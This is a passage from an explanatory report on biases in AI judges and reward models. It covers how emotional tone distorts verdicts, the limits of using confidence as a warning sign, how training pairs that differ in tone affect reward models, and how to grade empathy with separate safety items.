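All eight models still met the criterion for bias. Clef improved most, by 12 points, but 5 of those points came from putting the question and the answers in separate fields. The researchers also tested separate fields with a single question.

Splitting the judgment into separate criteria failed because tone affected every one. Averaged over the models, an emotional rewrite lowered the answer's probability by 0.26 on helpfulness and relevance, 0.25 on accuracy, 0.23 on depth, 0.22 on detail and 0.14 on creativity. An angry rewrite may well be less helpful, but it is as accurate as the original. A developer who kept only the accuracy question would therefore have removed almost none of the tone effect.

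Asking six questions also costs two to six times as much as asking one. The researchers tested this format only with typed decision models, so ordinary model judges, which can write out their reasons for each criterion, might respond differently.

### Why confidence gives little warning

For most biases, low confidence is a useful sign that a judge's verdict may be unreliable. Leaving aside emotional tone and fake citations on the better answer, the typed decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. About three in five changed verdicts came from the quarter of verdicts with a probability below 0.7. A developer could send that quarter to a second judge and catch many of the errors.

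Relying on verdicts above 0.9 doesn't work for tone, which reversed about half of them when it was on the better answer. A second judge would often make the same mistake. When a typed decision model changed its verdict on a tone prompt, a 2026 model judge also changed its verdict on that prompt 75% of the time, compared with 12% when the typed decision model kept its verdict.

These figures use the judge's confidence before the rewrite, but in practice a developer sees only its confidence when judging the emotional version, which may be lower. By a rough calculation from Jev's average shift, a tone rewrite lowers the probability Jev gives the better answer from 0.97 to about 0.3, so Jev would prefer the wrong answer with a probability of about 0.7 on average. Some of these errors would look like close calls, and others like ordinary, fairly confident verdicts.

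### Training reward models on pairs that differ in tone

Developers can try to remove a tone effect from a reward model by adding targeted pairs to its training data. The result depends on how they build the pairs.

| Pairs added to the training data | What the reward model learns about emotional wording |
|---|---|
| A plain better answer and an emotional worse one | It lowers the reward |
| An emotional better answer and a plain worse one | It raises the reward |
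| Both kinds in equal numbers | It has little effect on average |
| The same answer in two tones, labelled equally good | It has no effect |

The last row follows from the Bradley–Terry formula, but these labels need care. If developers label a scolding answer as equal to a polite one, the model learns that scolding users carries no penalty.

In a related test, Lai and colleagues rewrote the worse answers in a public preference dataset to include the biases that BiasScope had found, then trained two judges directly on the pairs. The table gives the judges' error rates on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better one is known.

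| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Original preference data | 20.6% | 23.2% |
| Data with rewritten worse answers | 13.3% | 20.3% |

Training on the rewritten data worked clearly better than training on the original data, which made both judges worse. Compared with no training, the gain was only about one point, and errors on safety questions rose from 13.6% to 20.2% for Mistral and from 13.5% to 15.4% for Llama. The rewrites mixed many biases, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on tone.

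Using this method for tone could backfire. It changes only the worse answers, as in the first row of the table on training pairs, which teaches a judge to penalise whatever the rewrites add. That helps when the judge overrates the added feature, but most judges already penalise emotional wording in maths and science answers, and this training would strengthen the penalty. A developer should therefore run the two-sided test first and add pairs that counter this effect.

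### Grading empathy

Neutral rewriting is unsuitable for judging empathy, because the wording is part of what the judge has to grade. It might turn "What a shock. No wonder you feel lost" into "Job loss can be disorienting", which no longer speaks to the person, so the reply would lose credit it deserves. It can also hide faults. "It's only a job" dismisses someone's feelings, but it would escape a penalty if rewritten as "Employment is one part of life", which sounds harmless.

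A better approach is to score behaviours separately, as the Lend an Ear framework does. Separate scores show the developer which ones to trust, though they don't shield the judge from tone. A single empathy score would have hidden, for example, how little Gemini agreed with experts when scoring the dismissal of emotions. The rubric should also score validating a person's feelings separately from endorsing their version of events.

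Safety needs its own items, and high scores on other items should not offset a failure on one of them. A reply that gets 5 out of 5 on three empathy items and 1 on safety still averages 4 out of 5. It is safer to fail the reply outright if, for example, it gives no crisis contact to someone planning suicide.

Experts still have to check the judge, and a small random sample will find few of the harmful replies it missed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are harmful and the judge catches 40 of them, about the rate that Bentley and colleagues found for suicide risk. The other 10 are among the 960 or so replies that the judge passed, so an expert who reads 100 of those at random will find about one. Experts will find more if they concentrate on conversations about self-harm or psychosis, and on users who reveal little about their risk.

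A version of the perturbation test also works for empathy if the developer decides in advance which scores should change. Replacing a validating sentence with a dismissive one should lower the empathy score. Adding "I'm so sorry you're going through this" to a reply with dangerous advice may raise the validation score, but the reply should still fail on safety.
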